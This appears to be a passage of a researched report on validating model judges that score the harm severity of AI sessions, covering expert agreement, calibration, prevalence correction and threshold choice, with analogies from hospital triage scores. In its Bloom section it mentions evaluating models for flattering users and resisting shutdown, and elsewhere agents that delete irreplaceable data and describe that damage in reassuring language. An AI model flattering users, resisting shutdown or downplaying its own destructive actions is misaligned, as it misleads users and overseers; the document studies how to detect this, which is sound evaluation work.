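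Asking that question takes little extra work. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings with an incomplete set. For a severity scale, experts could give every score they would defend, and the test could measure how often the judge's score is one of them. Apollo Research's staff thought that either 7 or 8 was justifiable for the production run described earlier, so a judge's score of 7 would count as correct, while Claude Opus 4.8's score of 5 would still be an error. If the experts' range includes scores on both sides of a threshold, the experts can't say whether the case belongs in the review queue, and the company needs a policy for such cases.

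### Whether judges agree with experts

An agreement figure may cover little, as MHSafeEval shows. Its judge used a five-level scale, but the experts gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so the comparison tests only the boundary between levels 1 and 2. It can't show whether a 4 is worse than a 3. The paper also dropped every dialogue that an expert found neutral, and those are probably the hard ones to judge.

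The paper describes the result as "strong alignment", although its kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39 and the same paragraph calls them fair. For one of the experts, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: 2 or more | 63 | 14 | 77 |
| Judge: 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 67 | 23 | 90 |

The judge caught 63 of the 67 dialogues that this expert considered harmful, which is good for a tool that searches for problems, but it also flagged 14 of the 23 that the expert considered harmless. The other expert considered 90% of the dialogues harmful, so a judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with that expert 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the real judge. This matters for the paper's main finding, that attacks drew harmful replies from all eight chatbots more than 90% of the time, because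 the paper counts a reply as harmful from level 2 upwards.

The upper levels seem no more reliable. In one of the paper's examples of level 4, a client prefers herbal supplements to prescribed antidepressants, and the counsellor answers that some people do prefer natural approaches. Elsewhere, the paper gives a nearly identical exchange as an example of level 2, except that the counsellor also asks what draws the client to that option. When a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rescored the chatbots' replies, it agreed with the first judge on whether they were harmful only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the chatbot. Both judges read the same replies, yet the paper attributes their disagreement to differences in how the chatbots behaved.

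Reese and colleagues got much better agreement. Their best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.75 with the two raters' agreed answers, close to the 0.80 between the raters. Two other judges had kappas of 0.68 and 0.56, and a majority vote of all three reached 0.74. The narrow questions probably helped. They contrast their result with an earlier study that found very little agreement using broad criteria and a ten-point scale. However, their questions don't measure severity. One is whether the reply gives any actionable advice, so "try to get some sleep" and "confront your neighbour" both count as yes.

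Agreement was worse in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026). Three experts with psychiatric training and four judge models used a 1-to-5 scale to rate ten replies to each of 1,000 mental-health messages on seven qualities, including safety. The researchers averaged the scores for each of nine chatbots and compared the experts' averages with the judges'.

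| Judge | Safety: ICC ignoring harshness | Safety: ICC including harshness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini | 0.26 | 0.12 |

For the quality of guidance, the same four judges had ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95 when harshness was ignored. The safety figures are very uncertain because they depend on only nine chatbots. Sonnet's 0.69 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.96.

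The judges' low ICC on safety is partly due to the narrow range of the experts' ratings. All nine chatbots averaged between 4.46 and 4.96, which left little difference for a judge to detect. The judges' scores were closer to the experts' on safety than on any other quality, with a typical error of about 0.7 points. But a monitor also has to detect small differences, because most of its cases are nearly harmless.

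Disagreement among the experts doesn't always explain a gap between them and the judge. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared three people with two model judges on customer-service calls. On a measure called irreversible action safety, the people's averages for one set of telecom calls were between 0.87 and 0.98, while GPT-4.1's was about 0.18. Some of the paper's recall figures are above 1, which is impossible, so its numbers may be unreliable. But a gap this wide suggests that the people and the judge interpreted the measure differently, and adding more raters wouldn't have closed it.

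### Matching the experts for the wrong reasons

A judge can match expert labels by detecting something that usually accompanies harm. Transcripts with serious harm may be longer, contain more error messages or use more violent words. A judge that responds to these features will do well on a test set and then miss serious harm in transcripts that lack them. Messick called the relevant requirement the substantive aspect of validity. As *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* applies it, a label has to come from the process the concept describes, and agreement with human labels can't show that it did.

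In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges with two kinds of edit. Irrelevant edits changed the text but not the quality being judged, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Relevant edits made a minimal change to that quality, so the verdict should have changed. Among judges that were steady under irrelevant edits, the average score for steadiness was 0.945, but the score for responding to relevant edits was 0.319. In a related comparison, all seven judges showed a gap in the same direction.

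The human labels may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only the surface form of the texts, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge could therefore agree with the labels fairly often without considering the quality it is supposed to judge.

Surface features can be legitimate evidence of harm. Threats usually contain threatening words, and human experts notice them too. It is therefore reasonable to use a judge that relies on these features to sort ordinary cases, but it is less reliable for catching an agent that describes its own damaging action in reassuring language. To test whether the score depends on the harm as well as the wording, a company could take real transcripts and change only the harm, for example by making the deleted database a disposable copy in one version and the only copy in the other.

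### Reference labels made by models

Expert time is expensive, so some researchers take their reference labels from other models, which creates the circularity that Apollo warned about.

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, found signs that models share views about harm that people don't hold. Pairs of graduate students ranked three small models' answers to each of 984 prompts by harmfulness. Three larger models ranked the same answers using the same criteria. The researchers scored the similarity of two sets of rankings from 0 to 1.

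| Compared with | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | – | 0.70 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.79 against GPT-4o's rankings and 0.60 against the students'. On 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, the experts agreed more with the students (0.66) than with any of the models (0.44 to 0.57). The students also found harm more often than the models did. All three models are now old, and the two experts were authors of the paper. Still, the models agreed more with each other than with people, even though they came from three different companies.

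Labels are less circular when the labelling model has information that the judge doesn't. Apollo's pipeline inserted a known failure into each session, so a judge that missed the failure couldn't be marked correct because the labels had missed it too. This makes the labels good evidence about whether judges notice failures. It doesn't make the severity labels less circular, because a model still estimates how bad each failure is. Even a small set of human labels can show whether those estimates are systematically too high or too low.

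### Bloom's 40 transcripts

Researchers at Anthropic made such a set for Bloom, a tool that tests how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as flattering users or resisting shutdown. One model invents scenarios and plays the user, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. The judge's task is similar to scoring harm severity, but the scores don't measure harm itself, since strong flattery may do no damage.

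To validate the judge, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 11 judge models with human labels for 40 transcripts chosen from across the range of scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus agreed with the human labels most often at the two ends of the scale. The team found no common cause for the few large disagreements, some of which involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

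Judges also scored 50 transcripts five times each. The Claude models' scores, particularly Sonnet 4's, almost never changed. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially on transcripts with higher average scores.

Forty transcripts are enough to identify a bad judge, because one whose true correlation with the labels was 0.3 would almost never reach 0.86 by luck. They are too few to measure the correlation precisely, and the true value for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.93. The observed correlation may also be inflated, because picking the best of 11 judges tends to select one that was lucky. In addition, the team developed its prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which it says probably helped both models.

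The transcripts also covered 12 behaviours, with only about three transcripts for each, so the result can't show that the judge scores any particular behaviour well. Because the team picked transcripts from across the range, the sample contained far more clear cases than ordinary use would. A wide spread of cases raises a correlation, just as it raises an ICC.

Selecting grave cases deliberately is still reasonable. If one session in 1,000 contains grave harm, a random sample of 40 has about a 96% chance of containing none, so a researcher who wants to test the top of the scale has to look for such cases. But a few grave cases are weak evidence that a judge recognises them reliably. If 10 of the 40 transcripts are grave, a judge that misses one grave case in five on average would still recognise all ten about 11% of the time.

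A company can make its test of the judge closer to real use by sampling its own sessions in score bands. It might have experts read 100 sessions that the judge scored 7 or more and 300 random ones that scored lower, without telling them the scores. It would then weight each band's results by that band's share of all sessions. The lower band is essential because a test of only flagged sessions can't find the harmful ones the judge missed. If the sample contains no severe cases, the company can add constructed ones, but it should report those results separately.

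### Comparing groups that should differ

Another way to test a score is to compare groups known to differ. A depression questionnaire, for example, should give higher scores to people in treatment for depression than to the general public. Psychologists call this known-groups evidence. It fits what *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists as hypothesis validity, meaning the measurements support what researchers already know about the concept.

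Gupta and colleagues made their own groups by writing hidden instructions that gave a model one of ten odd behaviours, such as defending the moral worth of objects or becoming more and more cheerful during a conversation. They ran Bloom on the altered model and on the same model without the instructions, with 50 conversations for each, and repeated this three times. The judge couldn't see the instructions. The altered model clearly scored higher for nine of the ten behaviours.

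The exception was self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. That explanation is plausible, but it shows a weakness of the method. When a comparison fails, the score may be faulty or the groups may not differ, and researchers can only tell which by reading the cases.

This evidence has an advantage over agreement with experts because the researchers knew which model had the instructions and didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion. But the test was easy in two ways. The altered models had strong, deliberate habits, so Bloom only had to detect large differences, comparable to the difference between a 2 and a 9. The researchers also used the same description of each behaviour to instruct the altered model and to define what Bloom should look for, and a real model's bad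 habits won't match a rubric's wording so closely. The comparison tests all of Bloom at once, including the model that plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the increasingly cheerful model scored only about one point above the normal one, compared with about six points when other models played the user.

Engineers could test a harm-severity score by comparing groups of sessions that differ in harm, such as those in which an agent deleted files that had a backup and those in which it deleted files that didn't. If the scores were the same for both groups, they would reflect the deletion but not the loss.

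### Checking triage against what happened next

The premise that expert ratings track actual harm is the hardest to test, and few people who build harm judges try. Research on emergency triage used to have a similar problem. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, cite a review in which more than 75% of studies of triage accuracy relied on experts who read patients' records or simulated cases.

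Sax and colleagues used later events instead. They took 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in California from 2016 to 2020 and compared the level that each patient got on arrival with the care that followed:

1. Five emergency physicians and three nurses sorted treatments and events into tiers by how critical they were. The top tier included a ventilator, admission to intensive care or death in the department, within set time limits for some events.
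2. They defined the errors. A patient at level 3 who needed a treatment from the top two tiers was undertriaged, meaning that the level was not urgent enough. A patient at level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two kinds of resource was overtriaged.
3. They refined these rules by reading more than 400 records, then tested them on 200 others. Clinicians who couldn't see the rules' verdicts agreed with them 96% of the time.
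4. They applied the rules to every visit.

By this standard, nurses mistriaged 32.2% of patients, overtriaging 28.9% and undertriaging 3.3%. The low undertriage rate is misleading because few patients are critically ill. Of the patients who needed a treatment from the top two tiers, only 65.9% had been placed at level 1 or 2. The others included stroke patients placed at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs. Studies of agreement among nurses, with kappas of around 0.7, could not have revealed this because they had no data on what happened to the patients.

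Undertriage rates also varied threefold between hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be undertriaged. If experts share such a bias, a judge that agrees with them will reproduce it, and doing so will raise the agreement figure.

Later events are also an imperfect standard. Sax and colleagues measured treatment, which depends on doctors' decisions, and the triage level may have influenced those decisions. Some patients got worse only after triage, so the nurse couldn't have known. Others arrived with chest pain, had one test and went home. The rules count them as overtriaged even if level 2 was a sensible precaution, which again shows the difference between potential and actual harm. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the undertriage may have mattered less clinically. The study also covers version 4 of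 the index, which has since been replaced.

Researchers can also use outcomes to compare scales with different levels. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a study of three triage systems. In-hospital mortality among patients in the least urgent category was 0.8% for the Emergency Severity Index, 6.3% for the Manchester system and 12.4% for a Dutch one. A scale is probably missing some serious cases if many patients in its lowest level die. But such comparisons can be unreliable because the lowest level may hold very few patients. In the California data, it held 0.8% of visits.

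A company could run a similar check on the harms that leave records. It would save the judge's scores when sessions end, decide in advance which later events count as harm, and have people who can't see the scores look for those events. The event might be a login from an unknown address after a key leaks, or data that nobody could restore after a deletion. The company would have to follow up some low-scoring sessions as well as the high-scoring ones.

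Without records of outcomes, the argument that the score measures harm depends on how much experience the experts have. An engineer who has spent years restoring deleted databases has seen how those cases end, so their severity ratings partly reflect outcomes. Few clinicians have followed patients through months of conversation with a chatbot, so their ratings of what one reply might lead to are closer to forecasts.

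## What a score says about the chance of real harm

A score of 8 out of 10 means the model judge rated the harm as severe, not that there is an 80% chance the session did real harm. The top of the scale is arbitrary and could have been 5 or 100. To find out how often sessions that score 8 are harmful, investigators have to examine a sample of them and count how many did real harm.

The same is true of hospital scores, including the Epic model's. Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan (2020) explain in *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* that a higher early-warning score generally means deterioration is more likely but "is not a direct estimate of risk". Græsli, Christensen and Toussaint (2026), in *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests*, linked NEWS2 scores from 36,865 ambulance requests in Oslo to Norway's register of deaths. Among patients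 who scored 7 or more, 1.9% died within a day and 15.5% within 30 days. The risk at a given score therefore depends on the outcome and the time period, and a judge's rubric usually specifies neither.

Calibration is how closely the probability people infer from a score matches how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated system gives each of 100 sessions a 30% chance of serious harm, about 30 of them result in serious harm.

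### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Many papers on judge models use "calibration" to mean that a judge's scores match the level of human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) defines it as a mapping from a judge's scores to human ratings. The paper compared 17 such mappings on four judges and five sets of ratings, and 14 of them significantly improved on the raw scores. The typical rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after mapping. Such a mapping can correct a judge's harshness, but a corrected score of 4 out of 5 still doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

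In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), "calibration" means adjusting model judges' scores for diagnoses, including a score for patient safety, to match 330 evaluations by expert panels. The average gap between judges and experts fell to zero, but the method guarantees that result on the cases used for the adjustment. The judges had been too strict, so the adjustment raised their scores. Because the maximum was still 5, the scores ended up closer together.

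*PRECISE* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean something closer to discrimination. It describes an ideally calibrated judge as one that scores relevant search results near 1 and irrelevant ones near 0. A judge that gave every relevant result 0.8 and every irrelevant one 0.4 would separate them perfectly but would be poorly calibrated, because 40% of the results scored 0.4 should be relevant and none would be.

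*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the strict definition. Its judge is a small classifier that gives the probability that an answer is correct. The paper groups answers by that probability and compares each group's average probability with the share of its answers that were correct. The two were fairly close, and dividing all the log odds by 1.75, which turns 90% into 78%, made them match almost perfectly.

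### The calibration plot and the Brier score

A calibration plot shows the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of harmful cases on the vertical axis. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the system overestimates the chance of harm, and points above it mean that it underestimates. Two numbers summarise the plot:

log odds of harm = a + b × (log odds of the predicted probability)

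The slope, b, should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0, cases predicted at 90% prove harmful 80% of the time, and cases predicted at 10% prove harmful 20% of the time. The intercept, a, should be 0, and statisticians usually estimate it with the slope held at 1. A negative intercept means that the predictions are too high overall. With an intercept of −1.04, cases predicted at 50% prove harmful 26% of the time.

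Both values come from a real model for diagnosing blocked heart arteries, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use as a case study in *Calibration*. They warn that even a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't guarantee that the points lie near the diagonal, so researchers should publish the plot as well.

The Brier score measures the average squared error of the predictions:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ(p − y)²

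Here N is the number of cases, p is the predicted probability of harm for a case, and y is 1 if the case proved harmful and 0 if it didn't. A lower Brier score is better, but a low score is easy to get when harm is rare. If 1% of cases are harmful, predicting 1% for every case gives a score of 0.0099 without distinguishing harmful cases from harmless ones. A judge's score needs to be compared with that baseline.

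A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models that predict a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Their AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who develops the disease than to a random person who doesn't. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, doctors using QRISK2 would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while doctors using NICE Framingham would treat 206.

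### Turning scores into probabilities

Suppose a company's experts read 2,000 randomly chosen sessions without seeing the judge's scores and find serious harm in 58 (2.9%).

| Score | Sessions | Harmful | Share harmful | 95% interval | Isotonic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.1–0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 0.4–2.5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 250 | 5 | 2% | 0.9–4.6% | 2% | 2% |
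| 4 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 2–8% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 90 | 9 | 10% | 5–18% | 10% | 8% |
| 6 | 50 | 8 | 16% | 8–29% | 16% | 16% |
| 7 | 30 | 9 | 30% | 17–48% | 30% | 28% |
| 8 | 18 | 9 | 50% | 29–71% | 46% | 46% |
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% | 46% | 64% |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 30–95% | 75% | 79% |

In this sample, sessions that scored 9 were harmful less often than sessions that scored 8, which is probably chance. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Where the data break that rule, it pools the neighbouring levels, so 8 and 9 both get 12 out of 26, or 46%. Logistic regression assumes a smooth curve, which here is

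log odds of harm = −6.25 + 0.76 × score

Each extra point roughly doubles the odds of harm. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a related statistical correction that turns a judge's output into the probability that a person would give each rating.

The two methods agree closely up to a score of 8, but at 9 one gives 46% and the other 64%. Eight sessions are too few to show which is closer. Only 30 of the 2,000 sessions scored 8 or more, so the estimates are least certain at the scores that matter most. The company can improve these estimates by having experts read more high-scoring sessions. Choosing sessions by score doesn't bias the estimated share that is harmful at each score, provided the experts read a random selection of the sessions with that score. With about 90 sessions that scored 9, the interval would narrow to roughly ten percentage points either side of the estimate.

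In the same example, dividing the scores by ten and treating them as probabilities would give an average prediction of 22%, when only 2.9% of sessions are harmful. The Brier score would be 0.070, worse than the 0.028 from predicting 2.9% for every session. The logistic curve gives 0.023, although it ranks the sessions in the same order as the raw scores.

A mapping from scores to the chance of harm can be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of case. Suppose the 26 sessions that scored 8 or 9 included 13 privacy cases, two of them harmful, and 13 deletions, ten of them harmful. The pooled rate of 46% would greatly overstate the chance of harm for privacy cases (15%) and understate it for deletions (77%). *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats judges' biases as errors of this kind. For example, a judge that favours long answers is overconfident when one answer is much longer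 than the other. The paper's method corrects the judge's confidence within many groups at once, and it improved both accuracy and calibration. The method estimates which of two answers a person would prefer, so a company would need harm labels to use it on severity scores.

### When harm becomes rarer or more common

Like positive predictive value, the probabilities in the table depend on how common harm is. If prevalence changes but harmful and harmless sessions each keep the same mix of scores, the odds at every score change by the same factor:

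new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

When 2.9% of sessions are harmful, a session scoring 8 has a 46% chance of being harmful. That chance would fall to about 8% if harm were ten times rarer (0.29% of sessions), and rise to about 92% if harm were ten times more common (29%).

The same NEWS2 score can correspond to different risks of death in different groups of patients. Scott, Tavaré and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology*, studied patients with COVID-19 in hospitals in the west of England in spring 2020. About 12% of those whose first score was 7 or more died within two days. In Oslo, only 7.2% of patients in the same band died within a week. Even among the COVID-19 patients with a first score of 0 to 2, 19% died in hospital.

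The formula is only a first approximation, because the cases themselves can also change. Blocked arteries were more common among the patients used to test the heart model (44%) than among those used to build it (31%), so its predictions should have been too low, but they were too high. A company that releases a new agent should therefore have experts label a new random sample of the agent's sessions. Van Calster and colleagues suggest first adjusting the intercept, which corrects the overall level of the predictions, and re-estimating the whole model if the new sample is large enough.

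### How seldom researchers check calibration

Medicine used early-warning scores for years with little evidence about their calibration. Gerry and colleagues reviewed 95 articles that developed or tested such scores. Of the 84 validation studies, 82% measured discrimination, but only 13 (15%) assessed calibration according to the review's abstract, or 15 according to its results section. Four studies published a calibration plot, and none reported a Brier score. The reviewers rated all 95 articles at high risk of bias, most often because of the statistical analysis.

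Eleven of the studies that assessed calibration used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into risk groups and tests whether predicted and observed outcomes differ. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the groups are artificial, the test often misses real errors, and its p-value doesn't show the size or direction of an error.

Calibration is neglected partly because a total score alone is not a prediction that researchers can check. They can test calibration if they attach a probability to each score, as in the table above, and check those probabilities on new patients. Without the probabilities, Fang and colleagues are right that nobody can assess the calibration of a whole-number score. Twelve of the 48 studies in their review tested or plotted calibration.

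Later reviews suggest that little has changed. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) covered 21 reviews of 343 studies and found inconsistent reporting of calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Other prediction models have a similar problem. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, about 90% of 1,417 validation analyses did not assess calibration.

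Small samples are part of the difficulty. Gerry and colleagues cite guidance that a validation study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, and preferably more than 200, but a quarter of the studies they reviewed had fewer than 35 such patients. The invented company has 58 harmful sessions, which is also too few. At a prevalence of 2.9%, its experts would have to read about 3,450 random sessions to find 100 harmful ones and about 6,900 to find 200.

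### Correcting a published rate

Many users of judge models never need a probability for a single case. They want to publish a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's conversations that are harmful. The share that the judge flags is a poor estimate of that rate, because it leaves out the harmful cases that the judge missed and includes the harmless ones that it flagged:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

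Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of conversations. The estimated true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.80 = 3.75%, less than half the flagged rate. In 10,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 319 of the 375 harmful ones and 481 of the 9,625 harmless ones, 800 in total.

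Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from cases that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses

variance = [f(1 − f) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp) ÷ m₀ + t² × se(1 − se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate among n conversations, t is the corrected rate, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful cases. If the company in the example had labelled 200 harmless and 100 harmful cases, its 95% interval would run from 0% to about 7%. Having the judge score a million conversations instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Labelling 2,000 harmless cases would narrow it to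 between 2.4% and 5.2%.

Those 2,100 labels might be more useful without the judge. If people read 2,100 random conversations and found 3.75% of them harmful, the interval would be about 2.9% to 4.6%. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels used directly, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Their corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

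The correction is more attractive when a company can reuse its labels. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately on harmful and harmless cases, so they can stay the same when harm becomes rarer, unlike the probability of harm at each score. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the correction stayed accurate when prevalence differed between the labelled cases and the cases being measured, while three other ways of using the labels did not.

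### When the correction fails

When harm is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to specificity. In the example, a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.95 would raise the estimate from 3.75% to 6.1%, and 0.93 would lower it to 1.3%. If the judge flagged only 4% of conversations, which is below its expected false-positive rate of 5%, the formula would give a negative rate. Lee and colleagues' interval stops at zero in such cases, but a negative estimate may mean that the specificity figure is wrong.

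The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless cases equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. In the counselling study *MHSafeEval*, the judge had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 39% (estimated from just 23 dialogues) by one expert's labels, so J was only 0.33. The correction would turn a flagged rate of 90% into 88%, but 95% into an impossible 103%.

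Using error rates measured elsewhere can introduce larger errors. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the judge Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's).

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
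|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the estimate worse, and its interval did not reflect the error. Using separate error rates avoided that false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. A company could repeat the shared-correction mistake by measuring its judge's error rates on one chatbot's conversations and using them to compare that chatbot's harm rate with a competitor's.

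Prediction-powered inference, the last method in the table, starts from the rate that people found in a labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate according to how much the judge's verdicts differ between the sample and the full set. If the judge is poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels. It was the only method here to get the direction right, though it overstated the lead. It needs labelled cases from each model, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if harm is more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full set. Drawing the labelled sample at random from the full set avoids that problem.

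Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing a judge-based rate say whether it is corrected, how many labelled cases the correction used, and whether those cases came from the same model. The report should also give sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

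Charts that count cases at each severity level are harder to correct. Lee and colleagues extend the method to more than two categories, but the extension requires the probability of every possible mistake, such as rating a 3 as a 4. A five-level scale has 20 such probabilities, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker's pilot, with ten incidents, was far too small to estimate them.

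## Choosing the threshold

Suppose 10% of the sessions that score 5 are harmful. Whether a company should review them depends on what a review costs and how much harm it could prevent, and the score includes neither. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden et al., 2019) therefore rejects the common beliefs that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data alone and that the threshold is part of the model.

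The invented company whose experts found serious harm in 58 of 2,000 sessions could use many rules to choose its threshold. The table applies six of them to the same scores.

| Rule | Threshold | Sessions flagged | Harmful sessions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the fewest errors | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Copy a common cut-off of 7 | 7 | 60 | 24 |
| Flag no more than 120 sessions | 6 | 110 | 32 |
| Treat a miss as 19 times as costly as a false alarm | 5 | 200 | 41 |
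| Maximise sensitivity plus specificity | 4 | 350 | 47 |
| Find at least 85% of harmful sessions | 3 | 600 | 52 |

Only one of these rules mentions costs, but all of them imply something about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### Copying a convention

The quickest method is to use the same threshold as everyone else. It needs no data, and staff who change jobs already know what the number means. Hospitals that use NEWS2, for example, apply the same thresholds of 5 and 7 whatever their mix of patients.

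Anyone who adopts a conventional threshold assumes that the score behaves the same way in the new setting and that errors have similar consequences for the new users. Authorities can also disagree about the right convention. Wynants and colleagues recount that in 2013 two American heart organisations lowered the accepted risk threshold for preventive cardiovascular treatment, and that a government-backed task force later raised it.

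Using a conventional threshold is even riskier with judge models, because they differ so much in harshness that a cut-off of 7 sets a different standard depending on the judge.

### Maximising sensitivity plus specificity

Researchers often calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold and choose the threshold with the highest sum, which also maximises Youden's J. For the invented company, the sum is 1.61 at a threshold of 3, 1.65 at 4 and 1.63 at 5. These differences are so small that another sample of 2,000 sessions could easily have given the highest sum at 3 or 5.

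Choosing the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity builds in an assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold by one level raises the sum only if the new level contains a larger share of all the harmful sessions than of all the harmless ones, which happens when harm is more common at that level than in the whole set. The method therefore flags every session with an above-average chance of harm, which here means above 2.9%. This is the right policy only if a miss is about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. If harm became ten times rarer, the implied ratio would rise to about 340, even if each miss did the same harm and each review took the same work as before.

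Minimising the total number of errors is worse. It gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, so a session is flagged only if harm is more likely than not. With this threshold, the invented company would review four sessions and miss 55 of the 58 harmful sessions.

### Fixing sensitivity

If missing harmful cases is the main worry, a company can start by deciding what share of them it wants to catch. It then collects cases that experts have labelled harmful and picks the highest threshold that catches that share. This relies on the collected cases being typical and on reviewers being able to handle however many flags result. Many harmful cases are also needed to estimate the share precisely. A threshold of 4 catches 47 of the invented company's 58 harmful cases, or 81%, but the true share could plausibly be from 69% to 89%.

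Wong and colleagues fixed sensitivity at 60% to compare version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems, using the 227,091 hospital encounters mentioned earlier.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
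| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The Michigan hospital would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would have had more false alarms with Michigan's 14. All four hospital systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before using it. This tuning didn't make scores comparable across systems, and it may have contributed to the differences, since each system was in effect running its own model.

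Wong and colleagues think the model predicts sepsis better when it begins outside hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Prevalence also affects the share of flags that are right. That share was lower at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROC, than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

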